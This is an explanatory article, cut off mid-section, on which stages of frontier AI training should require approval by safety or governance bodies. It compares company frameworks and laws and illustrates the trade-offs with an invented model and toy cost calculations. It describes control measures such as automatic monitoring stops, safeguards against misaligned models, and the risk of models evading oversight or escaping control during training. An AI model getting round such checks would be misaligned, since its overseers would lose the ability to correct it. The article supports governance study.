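# Which AI training decisions should need approval from a safety or governance body

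## What is being decided, and what counts as sign-off?

In AI development, sign-off is approval that a step needs before it can go ahead, given by a person or body outside the team proposing it. The models at issue are large neural networks that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own as agents. Developers commonly review a new model before releasing it to the public, but by then they have worked on it for many months and made most of the choices that shape it. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about which of those earlier choices should also need sign-off.

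### From pilot run to release

Take an invented model, Heron, which a large AI company wants to build as the successor to the one it sells.

Work on Heron starts with pilot scaling runs. The research team trains a series of much smaller models and fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the full-sized model would turn out. A research lead can usually start such a run without asking anybody. The small models are weaker than the one the company already sells, so they can do almost no new harm. The team has no evidence about Heron itself yet, only a forecast. Stopping one of these runs wastes a few days and very little money by the company's standards. Together, though, a lab's experiments are expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing costs, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of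 that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Requiring approval for every experiment would affect most of a lab's daily work.

The next decision, whether to start pretraining, commits far more money at once, and senior management normally makes it. Pretraining is the first and usually longest training stage, in which Heron learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of a frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and, if the trend continues, the cost of a single large run above $1 billion by 2027. It prices a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. Assuming the chips last four years, each day they stand idle costs $2 million to $3.4 million. During a pause, the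 company can use the chips for something else. Engineers also save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one, so the company loses the money spent on the run only if it abandons it.

Heron in mid-pretraining has no tools or users, but a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Training is much less reversible than use, according to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. A company that withdraws a model from its staff or customers ends the risks of that use, but a company that stops training still has weights worth stealing. Testers can measure each saved model at this stage, which gives better evidence than a forecast, but their results are likely to underestimate what the model could later do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)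 points out that later fine-tuning, better prompts and tools can raise a model's abilities substantially.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which Heron attempts tasks, often with tools such as a programming environment, and is rewarded for success. The teams in charge decide from week to week which tasks to set, which tools to allow and how long to continue. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the computing used to develop the speech model Moshi, reports that only pretraining had runs of more than five GPU-years (equivalent to one chip working for five years). These runs took 43% of pretraining's computing. No fine-tuning run exceeded one GPU-month, and runs of less than a GPU-week made up 66% of fine-tuning's computing.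 Moshi is far from the frontier and is a poor guide to how much computing a frontier RL run needs. Still, an approver can expect a few large decisions in pretraining and many small ones in fine-tuning.

During RL, Heron also begins to act, so it can do damage before anyone outside the team has seen it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with aircraft, whose safety risks emerge once they fly, whereas a loss of control over an AI system could happen during training. Evidence also improves during RL because testers can now set realistic tasks, although each further week of training changes the model they tested. If the company stops RL, it keeps the pretrained model and loses mostly time. OpenAI accepted such a loss in 2026. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a two-week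 pause in RL on its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

Internal deployment begins when the company's own staff or systems start to use Heron. Research and engineering managers usually make this decision, and it can go almost unnoticed because a researcher who asks Heron to repair a training script is testing the model and using it at the same time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists this blurred line between research and deployment among the gaps that can let working systems escape legal duties. This stage can last months. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

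Heron's access expands abruptly once internal use begins. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Heron might also help build its own successor, so a flaw in it could spread to later models. But internal use also gives the company evidence that testing did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, after which the company paused access. Pausing access is quick, but staff lose a tool they may have come to rely on, and the release is delayed.

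Executives then decide on release, using test reports, the record of internal use and perhaps the findings of outside testers. Once the model is released, anyone who wants to misuse it can cause harm, at a scale that no earlier stage allowed. If executives refuse, the company goes without the income its spending was meant to produce, possibly after announcing a launch date. The company can still withdraw Heron after release if customers reach it only through the company's servers, but not if it has published the weights. Once the weights are public, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, the choices made in training cannot be revised, and copies become hard to trace as versions spread.

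Real companies may divide development into broader stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. Pilot runs, pretraining and RL all fall within research, so Heron would be reviewed only after most of its training.

### Why the timing is in dispute

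Over these steps, the evidence about Heron grows, but a refusal could prevent a shrinking share of the possible harm. How fast that share shrinks depends on the kind of harm, as a toy calculation with made-up figures shows. Suppose Heron is in fact dangerous, and that a reviewer's chance of noticing rises from 20% before pretraining to 80% before release. The share of harm that a single checkpoint (a point at which somebody must review the decision) would prevent on average is that chance multiplied by the share of the harm that still lies ahead.

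| Checkpoint before | Chance of noticing | Public misuse: harm ahead | Public misuse: harm prevented | Theft and accidents inside the lab: harm ahead | Theft and accidents inside the lab: harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| RL | 40% | 100% | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Internal deployment | 60% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Release | 80% | 100% | 80% | 10% | 8% |

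If the danger is misuse by the public, a single check before release does best by a wide margin. If the danger is theft or an accident inside the lab, that check does worst, and checks before RL and before internal deployment do about equally well. So two people who agree about the value of evidence can still put the checkpoint at opposite ends of development if they worry about different dangers. They can also disagree about the 20%. Someone who trusts forecasts from small runs would raise it, which strengthens the case for an early checkpoint.

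The table leaves out mistakes in the other direction. A reviewer with little evidence will sometimes stop a harmless model. This mistake is more likely before pretraining than before release, but it also wastes much less money, because the company has spent little by then. A company could require approval at several checkpoints instead of one, but each would add a delay, and reviewers would spend time on harmless steps.

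Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk work in the planning phase, before the final training run. They argue that strong containment takes a long time to build, and that work done well ahead of deployment avoids the commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a release date. The developer can decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate, which test results would signal danger and what safeguards those results would require. This solves only part of the timing problem, because the developer cannot take the measurements a reviewer most needs, or search for surprises, until the model exists.

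### Notification, advice, approval and veto

"Oversight" covers arrangements of very different strength. A quick test is whether the step goes ahead if the reviewer never replies. If it does, the arrangement is weaker than sign-off.

Notification is the weakest form of sign-off. The team tells another party what it is about to do, and then does it. This lets the other party prepare, ask questions or build up an understanding over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats notification as the first of three steps for governments. Companies would first give notice of planned frontier training runs, and later they would have to carry out a risk assessment. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

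An advisory reviewer gives an opinion, and someone else decides. Inside a company, the adviser is usually a safety advisory group, a committee of senior staff from several departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, such a group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Advice isn't binding, but it can carry great weight in practice, particularly if it is on record and overruling it would look bad later.

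The first form of sign-off is approval by a manager outside the team that wants to go ahead. Some companies give part of this job to a responsible officer, a named person accountable for the whole safety policy. That officer may not be very independent if they are also the chief executive and accountable for the launch date. Campos and colleagues would have senior managers own the risk decisions and a separate chief risk officer challenge those decisions without making them.

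A company can also require several people to agree, which gives each of them a veto. For example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Anthropic's policy as naming both the chief executive and the responsible officer as approvers of stopgap safeguards. Adding vetoes makes a company less likely to approve a dangerous model but more likely to refuse a harmless one. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 50% chance of overlooking a dangerous model, all three overlook it one time in eight. If each also has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless model, at least one refuses it 27% of the time. Real reviewers mostly read the same report, so their judgments are not independent and both effects are smaller.

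The strongest form of sign-off is approval by people whom the company's management does not employ. They may sit on a board committee, which is made up of a few directors and has its own mandate. OpenAI's safety and security committee can require measures up to halting a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, about two formal requests for delay. A trust is separate from the board, and Campos and colleagues mention Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body with a similar oversight function. A regulator is outside the company, which cannot replace its members.

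External evaluators, independent organisations that test models or inspect a company's safeguards, are harder to classify. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving them access like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are the first to work this way at the company. Charnock and colleagues also ask for detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes to escalate a concern. An evaluator with only these powers can inform and warn but cannot hold up a training run.

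Safety documentation can support sign-off, but it serves only as notification unless someone can review it, find it inadequate and stop the step it covers. One form is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular step is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that continuing any frontier RL run should require structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for a report arguing that the model is safe to deploy.

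After-the-fact review looks at a decision once the company has carried it out, through audits, monitoring or incident investigations. It doesn't delay the work, and the reviewer can see what actually happened, which someone approving the decision in advance can't. It works well for mistakes the company can reverse and learn from, but the company can't reverse the theft of its model weights.

Automatic stop rules, set in advance, halt work when a measurement passes a certain threshold and keep it halted until a stated safeguard is in place. The threshold is often a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger protection. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep its security at a specified level or pause development. Software can enforce some of these rules directly. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's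 monitoring halts a research job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. Such rules work at any hour and don't depend on someone being willing to stop the work. But they catch only what people thought to measure, and somebody still has to decide whether the work may resume.

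## What do company frameworks and laws require now?

Most sign-off in AI development comes from rules the companies wrote for themselves. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have since made parts of those rules mandatory. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, treats the company frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. None of the laws lets a regulator approve a training run in advance.

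### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training real help in producing a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, such as by enabling an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the deadliest known ones.

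If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI can keep developing it but must not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. This difference makes sense because a model that coaches amateurs in weapon-making does harm only once they can use it. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems might attack OpenAI's own infrastructure during development, and the framework lists this possibility. When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and it must halt further development of a model at that level until it does.

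OpenAI's High threshold also applies before a model's release. It requires stricter security controls during development. For cyber abilities, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows how hard it is to write a stop rule that works in time. A model can meet the threshold by being a superhuman research scientist. The threshold is also met if OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three more generations before it met the second test and had to halt.

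The process for an ordinary release starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

Under the decision-making appendix of OpenAI's framework, a release has to wait only for leadership's approval, not the advisory group's. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without its participation. In OpenAI's words, the group has no ability to "filibuster". The group does approve the threat models, which describe how each danger could arise. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

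OpenAI's framework has no fixed checkpoint for pilot runs, the start of pretraining or RL. It applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. If forecasts suggest severe danger before release, OpenAI will pick "an appropriate checkpoint during development", which leaves both the forecast and the timing to the company. OpenAI has since added its November 2026 reviews between research, internal use and release, and separate guidelines for RL runs.

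OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It sets the bar for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, much lower than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into three risk tiers. The top cyber tier is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold but omits the halt rule. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. The document covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. It refers to the Preparedness Framework for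 more on who decides about deployment.

### Anthropic: from a pause rule to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, contained the clearest condition on training that any large developer had published. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company had to run full evaluations at least every three months, and the board was expected to approve them beforehand.

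Anthropic dropped that last approval in version 2.0, in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. It also moved the regular assessments from every three months to every six, or to each fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), whichever came first. In the review behind those changes, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to test more often at the expense of testing better, and that it could not forecast the safety margin the first version had required. Anthropic was partly relaxing a rule it had broken, but its complaint about frequency is plausible. The complaint matters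 for any scheme with many checkpoints, because the people who run the tests could otherwise be improving them.

The condition on training itself remained in place until 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. By 2026 the thresholds had become difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked.

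Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its influence and its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to following those industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

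The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. This is a serious drawback. A pause rule is useful mainly because outsiders can count on it when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that rewrites the rule before then makes its next rule less believable. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which strengthens the objection. OpenAI faced the same worry and wrote a narrower exception. It may relax a safeguard only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic could have done something similar. The new policy is open about what the company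 will not promise, though, and readers of the old one might have taken too much comfort from it.

Anthropic replaced the pause rule mostly with reporting. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones, with an argument about whether the benefits justify the dangers. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around the model's safeguards that would match all the participants in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals may well improve safety, but training runs can go ahead whether or not Anthropic meets them.

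The policy still requires several approvals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report, along with any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The officer's duties also include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy doesn't define "relevant", so it is unclear from the text whether starting a pretraining run always counts. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about a Risk Report after the executives have approved it.

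The board and the trust must approve the report themselves in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by claiming that its models add little to the danger others already create. A stronger check is sensible here because "someone else would do it anyway" is the argument a company under commercial pressure will find most tempting. But the executives still write the report, so they have a large say in whether it appears to rely on that argument.

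Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic would like them to finish before the board's review and may eventually require it. A full outside review is mandatory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge it.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past that threshold and clear evidence that no rival is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the relevant rivals can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match their safety, and delay until it does. The policy requires no delay when several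 companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that worries most people.

Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and AI probably accounts for much of that doubling. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in its filing to go public on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress,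 rather than on what it had seen in current models.

Under the policy, that determination calls for more security research, thorough logging of the company's own AI development, systematic tests of the model's behaviour and reports on all of these. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop or to get the board's permission for the next run. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic did postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time for security work. The company can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it had clarified in version 3.1.

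Company practice can also go beyond the written policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment that version 3.4 of the policy does not spell out. Such a review may be strict, but the company can change it without amending the policy.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, the developers must write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before external release. The third version, published in September 2025, extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research, so full sign-off is required at an earlier stage than release. However, the requirement applies only once a finished or nearly finished model has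 reached a dangerous level, so no one has to approve the start of pretraining.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 resembles OpenAI's. If a model reaches the high-risk level, Meta limits access to a core research team and doesn't release the model until the risk is reduced. At the critical level, Meta stops development. Both levels depend on whether the model would give someone the help they need to cause a specific catastrophe, such as a large cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon, so two reviewers could easily disagree about the same model.

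xAI took the opposite approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 and used numbers. To deploy a model, xAI wants it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider could check such criteria, which is more than one can say for most frameworks. But a model that lies in 49% of the test's cases would pass, and the criteria apply to deployment, after training has finished.

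In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese developer of open models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models can go into routine use, and yellow ones need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A red result means suspending development, deployment or both. Three of these four developers therefore have some rule that applies before release, but each rule takes effect only when a test result triggers it.

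### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, but does not need its approval. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before pretraining starts. If Heron, the invented model, needed 3 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over 90 days, it would pass the threshold after three days, but its developer would have known this for months.

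The Act also requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, details these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must carry out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which they can define by training compute, stage of development or the access a model has. OpenAI's framework gives two examples of triggers: the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that the risk has changed. Neither guarantees a check partway through a long training run.

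The Code comes close to a sign-off rule in one place. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each signatory makes that determination itself and could assign it to the executive who wants the launch. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. This lets European regulators block a model after its release, unless the developer has published the weights. Most of the Act's duties also depend on the model being placed on the market, and lawyers dispute how far they apply to a model that only its developer uses.

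California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It applies to developers who train, or start to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and RL, so a long RL run can push a model over the threshold. Heron would pass it after 30 days of pretraining. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

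All of these are duties to write something down and send or publish it. But SB 53 can also make a company's own approval rules legally binding, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. If the framework requires board approval for a training run, starting the run without it is a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than the cost of leaving the 100,000-chip cluster priced earlier idle for half a day, so embarrassment may deter developers more than the fine. A developer can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

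This gives companies a reason to promise little in the document that can be legally enforced. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but the explicit halt at Critical is in its other framework. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. There are innocent reasons to keep the documents separate, since the laws define risk differently and policies change often. Even so, the separation makes the strictest rules on training the hardest to enforce.

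New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December under an agreement that replaced the ban with transparency rules modelled on California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

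China comes closest to requiring a regulator's approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches. Much of their review concerns political content. The rules exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so training and internal use need no permission there either.

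Some of the pressure for further requirements comes from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation with compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A White House accord has also encouraged embedded evaluators. Amodei runs Anthropic, whose policy does not require it to slow any training run while careless rivals are close behind.

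The table shows the position in December 2026. "Approves" means that the step has to wait, and "told" means that it does not.

| | Pilot runs | Pretraining | Post-training, including RL | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing required | Halt at Critical; otherwise no fixed approval | Halt at Critical; separate 2026 guidelines for RL | Safety review must clear the model; leadership approves major new agents | Leadership approves; advisory group advises; board can reverse |
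| Anthropic | Nothing specified | Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions | Same as pretraining | Officer approves "relevant" decisions; public told within 30 days if an internal model poses much greater risks | Officer approves "relevant" decisions; chief executive and officer approve periodic Risk Reports; board and trust usually told, sometimes approve |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing required | No fixed approval | No fixed approval | Governance body approves large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Governance body approves models at a critical level |
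| Meta | Nothing required | Stop at critical level | Stop at critical level | Core research team only at high-risk level | No release at high-risk level |
| xAI | Nothing required | No fixed approval | No fixed approval | No fixed approval | Company applies its own numerical criteria |
| EU | Nothing required | Commission told above 10^25 operations | Code signatories evaluate at trigger points and judge the risk themselves | Code signatories judge the risk themselves; reach of the Act disputed | AI Office told; Commission can restrict or withdraw afterwards |
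| California, and New York from 2027 | Nothing required | Large developers publish a framework above 10^26 operations | Counts towards the 10^26 total; no separate duty | State office told of risk assessments | Public told through a report |
| China | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required | Authorities in practice approve public services that can influence opinion |

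## Is approval in advance better than review afterwards?

Most current rules let AI developers proceed and answer for the results later. AI development is too young to offer much evidence on whether this works better than requiring approval in advance, so the best evidence comes from other fields. That evidence generally supports advance approval for steps that are large, rare and hard to undo, and counts against it for small changes that a team can quickly reverse.

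### Shavell's four conditions

Under liability, people take whatever care they choose and pay for any harm they cause. Under safety regulation, they must meet an authority's requirements even if nothing goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four conditions that determine which works better. Requiring approval in advance is a strict kind of regulation, and review afterwards resembles liability as long as someone is penalized when it uncovers a mistake.

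Liability has an advantage over approval in advance when the people doing something dangerous understand it better than the authority does, because it leaves the decision with them. An AI developer knows far more about its own training run than a government office does. But its research team may know little about how someone would make a biological weapon, and it doesn't see the incidents that its rivals keep to themselves.

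Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a reason to prefer approval in advance. In the standard model of accidents, a company that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h, and a company that must pay for all the harm will choose it. A company with only y to lose, where y is less than h, will minimise x + p(x)y instead, so it will usually spend too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $200 million and halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution saves society $500 million on average. But a company that would be bankrupt after paying $20 billion saves itself only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. The same problem arises inside a company, because an internal review can end a research lead's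 career, but that penalty is tiny compared with the harm.

Regulation also works better when the people responsible have a good chance of avoiding a lawsuit. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If victims could trace and prove only one case in five, even a company rich enough to pay the full $100 billion would expect to save only $100 million from the precaution above.

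The last condition, administrative cost, usually favours liability, since courts and investigators have nothing to do until harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) points out that a regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not harm has occurred, which costs more. If a lab does 1,000 fine-tuning runs in a year and five cause harm, review afterwards requires five investigations, while approval in advance requires 1,000 applications. But the saving depends on someone noticing the harm, and a company may not notice that a thief has copied its model's weights. A regulator can also reduce its costs by inspecting a random sample.

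Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that regulation suits serious hazards to health or the environment. Some features of frontier AI favour liability, since developers know the most about their models and make many harmless decisions. Others favour regulation, since developers could not pay for a catastrophe and might not be caught. This suggests that neither system should be used alone for all AI development. The two can also work together, because a developer with approval can still be held liable for dangers it hid from the approver.

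### A rule for a single step

Shavell was comparing whole systems of law. For one decision, such as whether a particular run should wait for sign-off, a simple calculation is more useful. Approval in advance pays when

p·s·H > c + (1−p)·f·V

The left side is the harm that approval prevents on average, where p is the probability that the step is unsafe, s is the probability that the review catches an unsafe step, and H is the harm that later review could not undo. The right side is what the company loses on average from needing approval. It always loses c to review and delay. It also loses V, the value of going ahead, if the reviewer stops a safe step. The step is safe with probability 1−p, and the reviewer stops a safe step with probability f.

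H excludes any harm that the company could repair afterwards, which is why reversibility matters so much. Two steps for Heron, the invented model, illustrate this. In the first, a team fine-tunes Heron on an isolated cluster to make its writing more concise, and can go back to an earlier saved model if the result is bad. In the second, the company publishes Heron's weights, which it can never take back. All the figures are invented, and both steps have the same probabilities so that only the stakes differ.

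| | Fine-tuning for style | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the step is unsafe (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance review catches it (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm later review could not undo (H) | $200,000 | $20 billion |
| Cost of review and delay (c) | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Chance of stopping a safe step (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from stopping a safe step (V) | $1 million | $1 billion |
| **Harm prevented on average** | **$2,000** | **$200 million** |
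| **Cost on average** | **$149,000** | **$69 million** |

Approval costs more than it saves for the fine-tuning run. Even a reviewer who caught every unsafe run and never stopped a safe one would prevent $4,000 of harm at a cost of $100,000. An automated test might be worthwhile if it cost less than $2,000 a run and almost never stopped a safe one.

For publishing the weights, approval is worth nearly three times what it costs, but a bad reviewer could make it cost more than it saves. This would happen if the chance of catching a dangerous model fell below about 17%, or if the reviewer became too cautious and stopped one safe model in five, which would raise the average cost to $216 million.

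Nobody knows p or H precisely for a frontier model, so it is better to use the rule to find the point at which the answer changes. With the other figures unchanged, requiring approval to publish the weights is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above roughly 0.7%. Someone who puts that chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 10% should therefore both want the check.

The rule also leaves out how people change their behavior when they expect a review. A team might drop its riskiest plans, which would lower p before the review begins. In the example, a fall in the chance of danger from 2% to 1.5% would alone be worth $100 million. Or a team might check its own work less carefully because someone else will review it, which would raise p. The clearest evidence on which of these happens comes from company takeovers.

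### Compulsory votes on large acquisitions

Managers often pay too much for other companies, either because they are overconfident or because running a bigger company benefits them personally. For decades the UK required shareholders to approve the largest purchases by companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016) used this rule in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* to test whether approval helps. The rule used four ratios of target to buyer: assets, profits, the price offered against the buyer's market value, and total capital. If any ratio was above 25%, the purchase needed a vote. If the highest was between 5% and 25%, the buyer only had to announce the details. The study therefore compares approval with notification for the same kind of decision.

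Becht and colleagues took a random half of the acquisitions that such companies, excluding financial firms, announced from 1992 to 2010. Removing unsuitable cases left 1,264, of which 383 needed a vote. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's share price rose relative to the market by an average of 2.5% for purchases that needed a vote and 0.8% for those that did not. In total, buyers' shareholders gained $13.6 billion on the purchases that needed a vote and lost $3 billion on the rest.

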